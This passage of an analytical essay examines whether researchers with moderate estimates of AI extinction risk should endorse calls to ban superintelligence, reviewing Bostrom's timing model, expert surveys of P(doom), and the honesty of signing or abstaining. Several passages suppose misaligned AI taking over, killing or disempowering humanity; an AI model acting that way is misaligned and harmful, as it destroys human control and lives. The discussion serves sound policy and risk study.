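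His more elaborate version separates the time before anyone has AGI from a pause after someone has it but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the real system. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then at 25 percent for the next year, and then more slowly. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years across his eight scenarios. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should get to AGI quickly and then pause briefly. The October statement's signers asked for almost the opposite, since a ban on development would stop the work before anyone had the system that Bostrom wants researchers to study.

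He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But if his assumptions are right, someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should want a short pause late in development and should oppose a ban lasting decades.

### Objections to the model

One weakness is that Bostrom sets the yearly chance of dying at 2.5 percent, to fit an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is only about 0.76 percent, based on 170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people. It is lower because the world's population is fairly young, and most of the deaths implied by his average are decades away. Using the actual rate raises the best delay in the 20 percent case from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the change shows that the very short delays depend heavily on a simplification.

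In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected to the values in Bostrom's model. It measures only the length and quality of people's lives, he argued, but ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves the patient's wishes out of the decision to operate. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying alone. He added that he had discussed concern for children, and that concern for ageing parents favours building superintelligence sooner.

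Another commenter compared the stance to being willing to kill anyone who stood in the way of one's goal, and said the assumptions had determined the answer before any modelling. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. The commenter agreed but correctly pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. A person can discount future generations heavily and still think it matters a great deal whether there are any.

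In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objected that Bostrom never mentions consent, and said he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. He also doubted that an average person offered a life of 1,000 years would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030. This is a guess about an imagined conversation, but it fits Robinson's remark about loved ones, and it suggests that the public would see far less harm in delay than Bostrom does. The strong public buy-in demanded in the October statement is this kind of consent.

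One reader objected that Bostrom's model cannot account for the risk that the people who control a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Another complained that he never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, although he accepts that a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late. An advocate of a ban limited to superintelligence could use the same point, because medical research with weaker AI could continue under such a ban and would make waiting less harmful.

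The largest change comes from counting future generations. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly danger of waiting. If risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth in a year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 percent, a gain of about 2.5 percent. In Bostrom's own model, the danger of waiting is each person's 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying, so the two are nearly equal and the best delay is short. But if what matters is whether humanity survives, only a disaster that ends civilisation counts as a danger of waiting. If, for illustration, the chance of such a disaster from causes other than AI is 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about 29 years, with the same 20 percent estimate and the same safety progress.

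Delay carries risks on that view too. McAleese (2022) argued in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce most other risks to humanity, so postponing it leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. Delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined. On the figures above, those other risks would have to exceed about 2.6 percent a year for delay to increase total risk, which would be very high for the end of civilisation.

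The economic research on related questions that Bostrom summarises does not yield one acceptable level of extinction risk that a researcher could compare with an estimate of 20 percent. Hall and Jones argued in 2007 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and extra years of life matter more. Jones later showed that this can justify slowing growth for safety. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. The answer depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the acceptable total risk rose greatly if AI also reduced deaths. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might make humanity safer in the long run by shortening the period in which it can build doomsday technology but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

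### Harms of a badly made ban

A ban could also fail, or do damage even if it succeeded. The commenter with the 25 percent perspective gave this as the reason for not simply telling people that the race should stop, since there are many possible worlds that "the 'stop' coalition ends up making much worse". The commenter loosely compared this to leftists in Iran who confidently argued that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. In the commenter's view, they were in some sense correct, but they hadn't settled what should replace the regime, and it could have ended in such different ways that their argument was not a good one to broadcast.

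The analogy is weaker for the October statement than for a revolution, because banning something nobody has built yet doesn't remove an existing government. It is stronger for proposals that would create new powers. One commenter on Robinson's argument thought that whoever controlled the world's computing power under the book's plan would have enormous leverage and might become a permanent dictator. A defender of the proposal answered that each country would enforce the rules within its own borders under a treaty, as countries do with nuclear weapons, so no head of state could build dangerous AI without risking war or sanctions.

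The critic replied that governments can control uranium without controlling how everyone uses electricity, but AI chips are a general-purpose technology, so controlling them means intruding on every person and industry. The critic also argued that China and the United States wouldn't risk war over AI unless they were nearly as sure of doom as Yudkowsky is, so the treaty might be ineffective abroad while each government kept its new tools of control at home.

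The first reply is overstated for now, because the most advanced AI training takes place in very large data centres, which a government can monitor without inspecting every laptop. But Bostrom notes that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, people could eventually run dangerous models on consumer machines. A long ban would then need increasingly intrusive enforcement. The second reply is harder for moderates to answer, because they would have to persuade governments to threaten one another over a one-in-five risk rather than certain doom.

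Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Developers could carry on in less scrupulous countries, or in military projects under a national security exemption. If hardware kept improving while AI development stopped, progress after the pause could be explosive, and the world would have no experience of living with weaker systems. A temporary moratorium could also become permanent. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign could do good, for instance by raising funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative. He gives no probabilities for these effects, so a researcher can't tell from his list whether the expected harm is 1 percentage point or 10.

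A ban could also hinder the research that would justify lifting it. The LessWrong post *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* points out that the book's plan includes a ban on publishing AI research, and that safety research overlaps heavily with research that makes AI more capable. Soares has supported interpretability work while urging researchers to keep it private when it could significantly advance AI's abilities. If a law required the same secrecy across the whole field, outside researchers would find it much harder to check results held by companies and governments. That would make it harder to reach the scientific consensus that the October statement requires.

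How much harm a pause does depends on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks the safest kind is one in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, since this needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. He says leads are now only a few months long, so such a pause would be short. A moratorium by one government can last longer but may shift the work to the military or to other countries. An international prohibition with good verification avoids some of these problems but is more likely to become permanent, because no country would be left where development could continue. He thinks a smaller agreement may be possible, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

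### Smaller measures instead of a ban

MacAskill's strategy is the best-known version of the package in the worked example. He thinks the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high, giving 1 to 40 percent as an example, and in a podcast interview he put his own estimate between 1 and 10 percent. He argues that the right response to such odds is to pursue many technical and political measures that each help a little. He thinks many of them are easy wins and that people should be pushing on most of them now.

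The strategy includes mechanisms to slow what MacAskill calls the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems start to do AI research and progress speeds up sharply. His best guess is that the explosion would compress three to five years of progress into one. He supports giving governments the means to monitor computing power, because he thinks it is good for society to have more options. But he was unsure whether slowing AI in 2025 would help, and leaned slightly towards thinking faster progress at that stage was good. Starting the explosion earlier, while computing power was scarcer, might stretch it out and make society take notice sooner. So MacAskill and the signers of the October statement could both call themselves supporters of slowing AI and still disagree about what to do this year.

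A commenter replied that MacAskill's easy wins might make people feel better but wouldn't bring the risk down to a comfortable 0.1 percent, and probably not even below 50 percent. A moderate who puts the risk at 20 percent can't use this argument, because they already think the risk is below 50. They can use a milder version, that the smaller measures would reduce the risk only slightly, as in the worked example where the package lowers it from 20 to 17 percent. The commenter also asked why anyone should be confident that the smaller measures would be enough. MacAskill had asked how Yudkowsky and Soares could be so sure that only a global moratorium would make any difference and that all other work would fail, including work done with the help of AI at about human level. Neither MacAskill nor the commenter estimated how much risk the smaller measures would remove, though the choice between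 a ban and the package depends on it.

MacAskill accepted that somebody could logically believe in a 10 percent chance of ruin that only a global moratorium could reduce, "but I don't know anyone who has that view". This is a fair answer to people who cite a 10 percent risk as if it made a moratorium the obvious remedy. But a moderate can support a ban while believing only that it would do more good than the smaller measures, or that adding it to them would do enough extra good to outweigh its downsides.

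## What researchers in the field believe

When a researcher publicly backs a ban, journalists and politicians will usually treat the endorsement as evidence of what experts think. To judge whether that evidence misleads them, the researcher has to know what colleagues believe. Machine-learning researchers in general typically put the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe at about 5 percent, while the much smaller number of people who work on AI risk typically put it at about 25 percent.

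### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The best-known figures come from a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, found email addresses for about 20,000 of them, and offered $50 for taking part. They got 2,778 responses, which they put at 15 percent of the people they contacted.

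Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, they had to assume that AI able to outperform people at every task will exist at some point, and divide 100 percent among long-run outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other had three wordings, and each respondent saw one, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10 percent or more |
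| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

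The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave much larger numbers. About one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more. For the two wordings in the middle of the table, the spread of answers implies a 75th percentile somewhere between 19 and 25 percent. A moderate with a 20 percent estimate was therefore more worried than roughly three-quarters of these researchers.

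The answers aren't fully consistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the people who saw the narrower wording gave a median twice as high. The question in the top row assumes very powerful AI, which should push answers up, but it produced the lowest mean, probably because respondents had to divide 100 percent among good outcomes as well as bad ones. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects, citing an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was worded. The 5 percent figure is good evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but it is poor evidence about whether the right number is 2 or 10.

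Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that worried researchers were keener to respond to the survey, which would make the results overstate the field's concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, replied that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. That is a strong answer to the charge that people already interested in the subject inflated the result, but it also means that many of the estimates behind the 5 percent came from people who have barely considered the matter.

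Respondents answered the survey three years ago, seven months after the release of GPT-4. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, while answers to the questions about extinction hardly changed. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and wrote in 2025 that the results were coming soon.

Field (2025) surveyed a much smaller group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and 111 responded, about 10 percent. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements rather than asking for probabilities. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed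 with both statements.

Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63 percent of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

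### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP. Not all of them are AI researchers. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who took part in that earlier round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate answers for a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

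| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If an expert with the median risk estimate of 2 percent came to expect rapid progress, their estimate would rise to the bottom of the moderate range with no change in their other views.

The institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Hadshar described it in a summary written with the institute's staff. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 was 12 percent, compared with about 2 percent for the superforecasters. For human extinction from AI, the figures were about 3 percent and 0.4 percent. Leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of answers on extinction ranged from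 about one in a million to 37 percent.

Zach Robinson quoted a range of 0.4 to 3 percent when he criticised the book's confidence. A supporter of the book could have quoted 12 percent from the same tournament just as accurately.

### People who work on AI risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 answers that respondents agreed to make public, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the full set ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Nine people gave 70 percent or more.

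Moderate estimates are normal in this group, and near-certainty is unusual even here. But the organisers invited the respondents, and people who think the risk is negligible rarely become leaders in reducing it. One commenter thought the invitations favoured a single cluster of opinion that represented perhaps 30 percent of views on the subject. Another listed groups with different views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of the groups on that list were decently represented.

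Self-selection can be even stronger in an event audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees at Harvard using almost the same question as Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent band. The paper attributes the difference from Grace and colleagues' result mainly to who chose to attend, an added word asking people to imagine "unimpeded" AI development, and two more years of rapid progress. If a campaigner polled a sympathetic audience, the result would reflect who was there, even if it were reported as informed opinion.

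### Why the figures don't line up

Many disagreements about risk estimates arise partly because people are estimating different outcomes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation to others. MIT FutureTech classes an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same date, the panel's estimate was 1 or 5 percent, depending on the speed of progress.

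Shlegeris's estimate of the risk depends heavily on whether the question is about AI takeover or human extinction. In 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He also said he mostly agreed with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood Research, in which a takeover has about a 25 percent chance of leading to human extinction over the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9 percent chance of extinction from a takeover in the next ten years.

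People also estimate risk over different periods, so a bare "10 percent" can stand for different views. A 10 percent risk within a decade is much worse than a 10 percent risk by 2100. If the same 10 percent risk recurred in every decade until the end of the century, the total would be about 54 percent. If the danger came only with the arrival of superintelligence, and it arrived within the decade, the total could stay at 10 percent.

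The largest confusion comes from conditional estimates. If there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds an AI able to defeat humanity by a given date, Raemon's conditional 60 percent becomes an overall estimate of 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5), assuming that there is no danger without such an AI and that its arrival date doesn't affect how dangerous it is. A second researcher might put the conditional risk at only 33 percent but be 90 percent sure that somebody will build such an AI, which also gives a P(doom) of about 30 percent. Yet only Raemon thinks that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

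### What participants in the dispute have said

Public attention to individual researchers' risk estimates jumped in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate above 10 percent within the next decade (Fortune, 2026).

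*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his figure alongside two higher ones from the same period. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent without specifying a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking the three estimates as 10, 50 and 70 percent would be misleading because they are for different questions.

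| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Condition or time span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | No figure in the title or thesis; "overwhelmingly more likely" in the online supplement | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques |
| Raemon, September 2025 | About 60% | Everyone dies | If anyone builds an AI able to defeat humanity |
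| Raemon, September 2025 | About 80% | Unrecoverable catastrophe | Same condition |
| Neel Nanda, September 2025 | Above 20% is "highly defensible"; not given as his own estimate | People die | If superintelligence comes on the current trajectory |
| William MacAskill, on a podcast | 1–10% | Existential catastrophe from AI, depending on the definition | None stated |
| William MacAskill, 2025 | 1–40%, as an example of a high but not extreme risk | AI takeover | None stated |
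| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | Overall estimate |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover | Within ten years |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

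*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's risk estimate as more than 95 percent. Its estimates range from under 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Raemon objected that Nanda's figure of 98 percent for the book was a response more to its confident tone than to its arguments.

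The lowest figure in the table comes from a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and who showed the working:

- a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30 percent chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned
- a 30 percent chance that researchers then fail to fix the problem
- a 40 percent chance that no alarming near miss leads people to shut the systems down
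- an 80 percent chance that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone

Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have gone wrong. Multiplying the five gives 2.6 percent. The blogger points out that setting every step at 80 percent gives about one in three, and 90 percent gives 59 percent. People who agree on the structure of the argument can therefore reach totals from a few percent to more than half by disagreeing moderately about each step.

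This blogger's 2.6 percent covers only misaligned AI. The blogger gives a further 8 percent or so to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two don't overlap, the total is almost 11 percent. So someone whom readers would take for an optimist has a moderate estimate once the question covers any permanent catastrophe caused by AI.

### How many researchers want a ban or a pause

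There appears to be no good survey of how many AI researchers favour banning superintelligence, or even pausing its development. We can't infer this from their risk estimates, as Nanda's refusal to back a ban and the OpenAI employee's support for one on dangerous superintelligence show.

In the 2023 survey, the closest question to one about a ban was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, including 5 percent who wanted it much slower, while 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose something faster. Respondents could not choose to stop progress. About 70 percent, twice the share that preferred slower progress, wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. Respondents who wanted faster progress in 2023 may have changed their minds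 now that progress has sped up.

Field came closer by asking when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", which fits the October statement quite well but a permanent ban poorly. However, only roughly ten respondents, about 9 percent, were safety researchers, and most of them came through one fellowship programme in Cambridge that had also supported his work. Across the full sample, he found little agreement.

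The organisers of the February 2026 summit asked which kinds of work deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy ranked near the top, and only 15 percent of respondents picked technical safety research. The organisers didn't ask about a ban, but one respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium and would have given it "much more".

Signed statements are easier to find than surveys of researchers' views. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026), who gives the total as 1,324, quotes its central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Dario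 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked for the ability to slow down, which a signer could support while thinking that governments should never use it. Amodei could therefore sign this statement even though, by Tegmark's account, no chief executive of an American frontier company had signed the October statement.

The total shows that enough employees at the companies are concerned to organise collectively. It doesn't show what share of them agree, because nobody has counted those who read the statement and declined to sign. The same is true of the October statement.

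### One sentence about what experts think

Campaigners sometimes summarise these surveys carefully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, quotes the 38 percent figure from 2023 with its condition that AI can outperform humans at all tasks. It also describes a broad consensus that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. The surveys offer reasonable support for this modest claim, since 77 percent of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned. They offer no comparable support for the halt the paper proposes.

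Most AI researchers who have answered surveys put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 percent or more. People who work on AI risk usually put it higher, but few in either group think it nearly certain. A campaigner who says that experts support a ban should name the experts who have said so.

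## Whether a joint endorsement misleads the public

When a researcher with a moderate risk estimate signs a call for a ban alongside people who think disaster is almost certain, the public may assume that the researcher thinks so too. If the researcher declines to sign, the public may assume that only a fringe wants a ban. Either choice can mislead the public about what experts think, even if the researcher never lies.

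How much this matters depends on what honesty requires. The least demanding standard is to assert nothing false. A stricter one also rules out true statements that the speaker can foresee will mislead most listeners. People may also have a duty to correct false inferences about their views once they learn of them.

If honesty only requires asserting nothing false, then whether an endorsement is honest depends on the document's wording. Under this standard, a moderate who wants the prohibition can sign the October statement but usually can't endorse the book's title as literally true. Not signing is always honest, because it asserts nothing. This is a weakness of the standard, since it would also excuse someone who knew that everybody had misunderstood their silence.

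Signing and abstaining can both mislead the public in ways a researcher could foresee. Readers interpret a signature by who organised the letter, who else signed it and how newspapers covered it, and they notice a missing name if they expected to see it. Because someone will misread almost anything, a sensible limit is to hold people responsible only for mistakes that many readers will predictably make.

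Whether a researcher meets the duty to correct depends on what they do afterwards. A signer who tells a reporter that they put the risk at 20 percent has met it, and so has someone who declined to sign and writes that they want the race to stop but couldn't accept the wording. A researcher who sees a newspaper misdescribe their view and doesn't correct it has failed in that duty, whether or not they signed.

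### A hundred researchers

Suppose someone invites all 100 researchers in a field to sign a call for a ban that gives no probability of disaster. Fifteen are nearly certain of disaster and sign. Another 35 have moderate risk estimates and favour a ban. The other 50 see little risk, oppose a ban and don't sign.

If the 35 moderates sign, the list has 50 names, and a reader who assumes every signer is nearly certain of disaster will count 50 such people when there are 15. If the moderates abstain, the list has 15 names, and a reader who assumes everyone absent opposes a ban will count 85 opponents when there are 50.

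| | Nearly certain of disaster | Opposed to a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True numbers | 15 | 50 |
| What a reader who makes both mistakes counts if the moderates sign | 50 | 50 |
| What the same reader counts if the moderates abstain | 15 | 85 |

Whether or not the moderates sign, readers put the same 35 people in the wrong group, but they misjudge different things. If the moderates sign, readers can see how many researchers want a ban but misjudge how confident those researchers are of disaster. If the moderates abstain, readers misjudge how many want a ban. Signing therefore helps a legislator who mainly needs to know whether experts support a ban, but hurts a journalist writing about how likely experts think extinction is. Even the legislator could be misled, because someone who thinks half the field is nearly certain of disaster might accept much harsher enforcement than the moderates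 want.

The number of readers who make each mistake also matters. If 60 percent take signing to mean near-certainty and 30 percent take not signing to mean opposition, signing leads to an average overcount of 21 people and abstaining to one of 10.5. If the percentages are swapped, abstaining leads to the larger overcount. The participants in the dispute had strong impressions about which mistake is more common but offered anecdotes rather than measurements.

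The example overstates the benefit of signing in one respect, because no real invitation reaches everyone. If it reached only 40 of the 100, in the same proportions, the list would have 20 names if the moderates signed and 6 if they didn't. A reader who equates absence with opposition would count 80 opponents in the first case and 94 in the second. Both counts are far too high. Without the moderates, the reader overcounts by 44, and their signatures would reduce that by only 14. Few readers go through a long list anyway. They see a headline and perhaps five famous names, so a little-known researcher's signature changes the public's impression much less than Geoffrey Hinton's.

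### How joining can mislead

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with large parts of the book, but told Soares in the comments on *The title is reasonable* that if he said he agreed with it, integrity would oblige him to add caveats about the words "everyone dies". He expected an AI takeover to kill most people, but put the chance that it would kill everyone at perhaps 30 percent. He therefore thought the book's title was literally wrong, and said he would think so even if he considered a takeover much more likely. He would have preferred Yudkowsky and Soares to write that a takeover would be extremely bad and would kill at least billions.

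Soares answered that he thought survival less likely than Greenblatt did and also counted more outcomes as death, such as an AI changing people as thoroughly as breeders changed wolves into dogs, or keeping only digital copies of them and selling those to aliens. He argued that ordinary readers would call most such outcomes death, and that a book title has no room for exotic exceptions. Greenblatt was willing to call many of these outcomes death too, but he expected that in most takeovers some people would survive in the normal sense of the word, so better definitions would not have removed the disagreement.

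His argument is decisive against a moderate endorsing the book without comment, because that would assert something false. It does not apply to the October statement, whose signers make no claim about who would die.

Shlegeris made a broader complaint to Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI. He said Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to focus on the claim that building superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to end with misaligned AIs killing everyone, which he and MacAskill reject. He thought much weaker claims would have been enough for most of the decisions people face. Bensinger agreed that critics were entitled to attack whatever Yudkowsky and Soares had emphasised, but he wanted those critics to stress the weaker claims too, since everyone in the conversation accepted them.

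If most people have heard of a ban only through the book, a moderate who signs any call for a ban, even one that states no probability, can foresee that some readers will assume they accept the book's thesis. MacAskill asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, what readers would take the book to be about, to keep his own biases out of the answer. It described a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto, in which any superintelligent AI will wipe people out unless governments ban frontier AI and are ready to sabotage or bomb rogue data centres. That is one model's guess, and asking some readers would have been better. If the guess is roughly right, though, people who endorse the book without comment will seem to support bombing rogue data centres and to be nearly certain that superintelligence would wipe people out.

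The October statement is less likely to mislead the public in this way, since it mentions several dangers besides extinction and some of its signers, such as Steve Bannon, clearly don't work for MIRI. A newspaper that reported the signatures beside an interview with Yudkowsky would bring the problem back.

### How staying out can mislead

In the essay on courage that MIRI published, Soares described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would begin to improve itself and wipe out humanity, starting in perhaps as little as three years.

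A critic in the comments objected that this anecdote shows which beliefs go over well with officials rather than how to express them. The anecdote is also relevant to honesty, because if the guests were more worried than they let on, they told the official true things that would have led a less informed person to underestimate their worry.

Soares suspected that quarrels inside the field make this worse. He suggested that people who spend their time debating whether the risk is about 25 percent or above 90 come to think of themselves as uncertain, and forget how confident they are that the race is reckless and that the world would be better off if it stopped. An official who asks one of them how bad things look hears only wavering between 25 and 90. Soares wanted the speaker to begin with what he thought both camps accept, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little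 idea of what they are doing.

Shlegeris was sceptical, saying he didn't know anyone who lacked conviction in front of officials for this kind of reason. Another commenter replied that few people they knew consistently speak with the courage of their convictions when the stakes feel high, and that anyone who couldn't think of someone who falls short should consider whether their standards were far too low. Neither had data. Soares's example is still a clear case of misleading someone with true statements, because an answer that covers only the disagreement leaves out what an official most needs to know.

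Some moderates agree with Soares less than he supposed. The commenter with the 25 percent perspective, who feared the harm a movement to stop AI might do, said they couldn't "honestly broadcast" that the race is ridiculous and should stop unless they were more specific about what they wanted from that movement. This is a good reason not to repeat Soares's sentence. If someone who would oppose most ways of stopping the race calls for it to stop, the audience will expect support that won't come. But this is a reason to say something more precise, and it doesn't justify giving an official only a range of percentages.

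Soares also reported that many people in Washington think sceptics such as Yann LeCun represent the scientific consensus and that only a few radicals disagree. He thought that "there's actually a pretty big problem here" was much closer to a consensus. He is right, since surveys show that a typical machine-learning researcher takes the risk of catastrophe far more seriously than LeCun does. If Soares's account of Washington is accurate, worried researchers who keep quiet leave officials' mistaken impression uncorrected.

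In the discussion of *The title is reasonable*, Raemon quoted a tweet in which Soares said it was weird that AI people call him "overconfident" when they could be telling the world that they, too, think everyone should stop. Soares added that they could say this without giving up their own work. Raemon took the frequency of such behaviour as a sign that the bias towards thinking everything will be fine was doing more damage than the bias towards sensational claims.

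Drake Thomas, a LessWrong member, offered the innocent explanation that people argue against whichever important mistake their audience is making. On LessWrong, Thomas argues that even badly flawed plans for controlling AI have some chance of working, and rarely mentions that it would be nice if everyone stopped, because everyone there knows it. Among people who just think AI is cool, Thomas argues that the technology is insanely dangerous. Thomas accepted Soares's complaint about writing for a broad audience, and thought that even on LessWrong critics should briefly signal what they agree with.

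That is a sensible way to apply the rule about foreseeable false inferences. A critic of the book can leave shared worries unstated among people who hold them, but can't expect strangers to infer them. Soares's complaint therefore holds against critics who address the general public but is weak against people who pick apart arguments on a specialist forum.

It is harder to establish whether people draw conclusions from silence alone. One participant in the dispute said that when company staff warn of great risk without saying they would like everyone to shut down, themselves included, the omission is conspicuous, and that several elected officials had noticed it. This is a secondhand account of a few conversations, and the officials had some reason to expect those staff to speak up.

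Silence can also mislead the public. Nina Panickssery, who argued with Raemon in the same thread, thought the case for doom much weaker than he did, but would almost have pressed a button that peacefully prevented further AI progress, even to avoid a tiny risk of everyone dying. Since no such button exists, and attempts to stop AI might add more risk than they removed, Panickssery didn't want to spread the message that people are doomed unless they stop. Someone who noticed that Panickssery's name was missing from a list of ban supporters could correctly infer doubts about a ban but might also wrongly conclude that Panickssery was relaxed about extinction.

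### Bensinger's misreading of MacAskill

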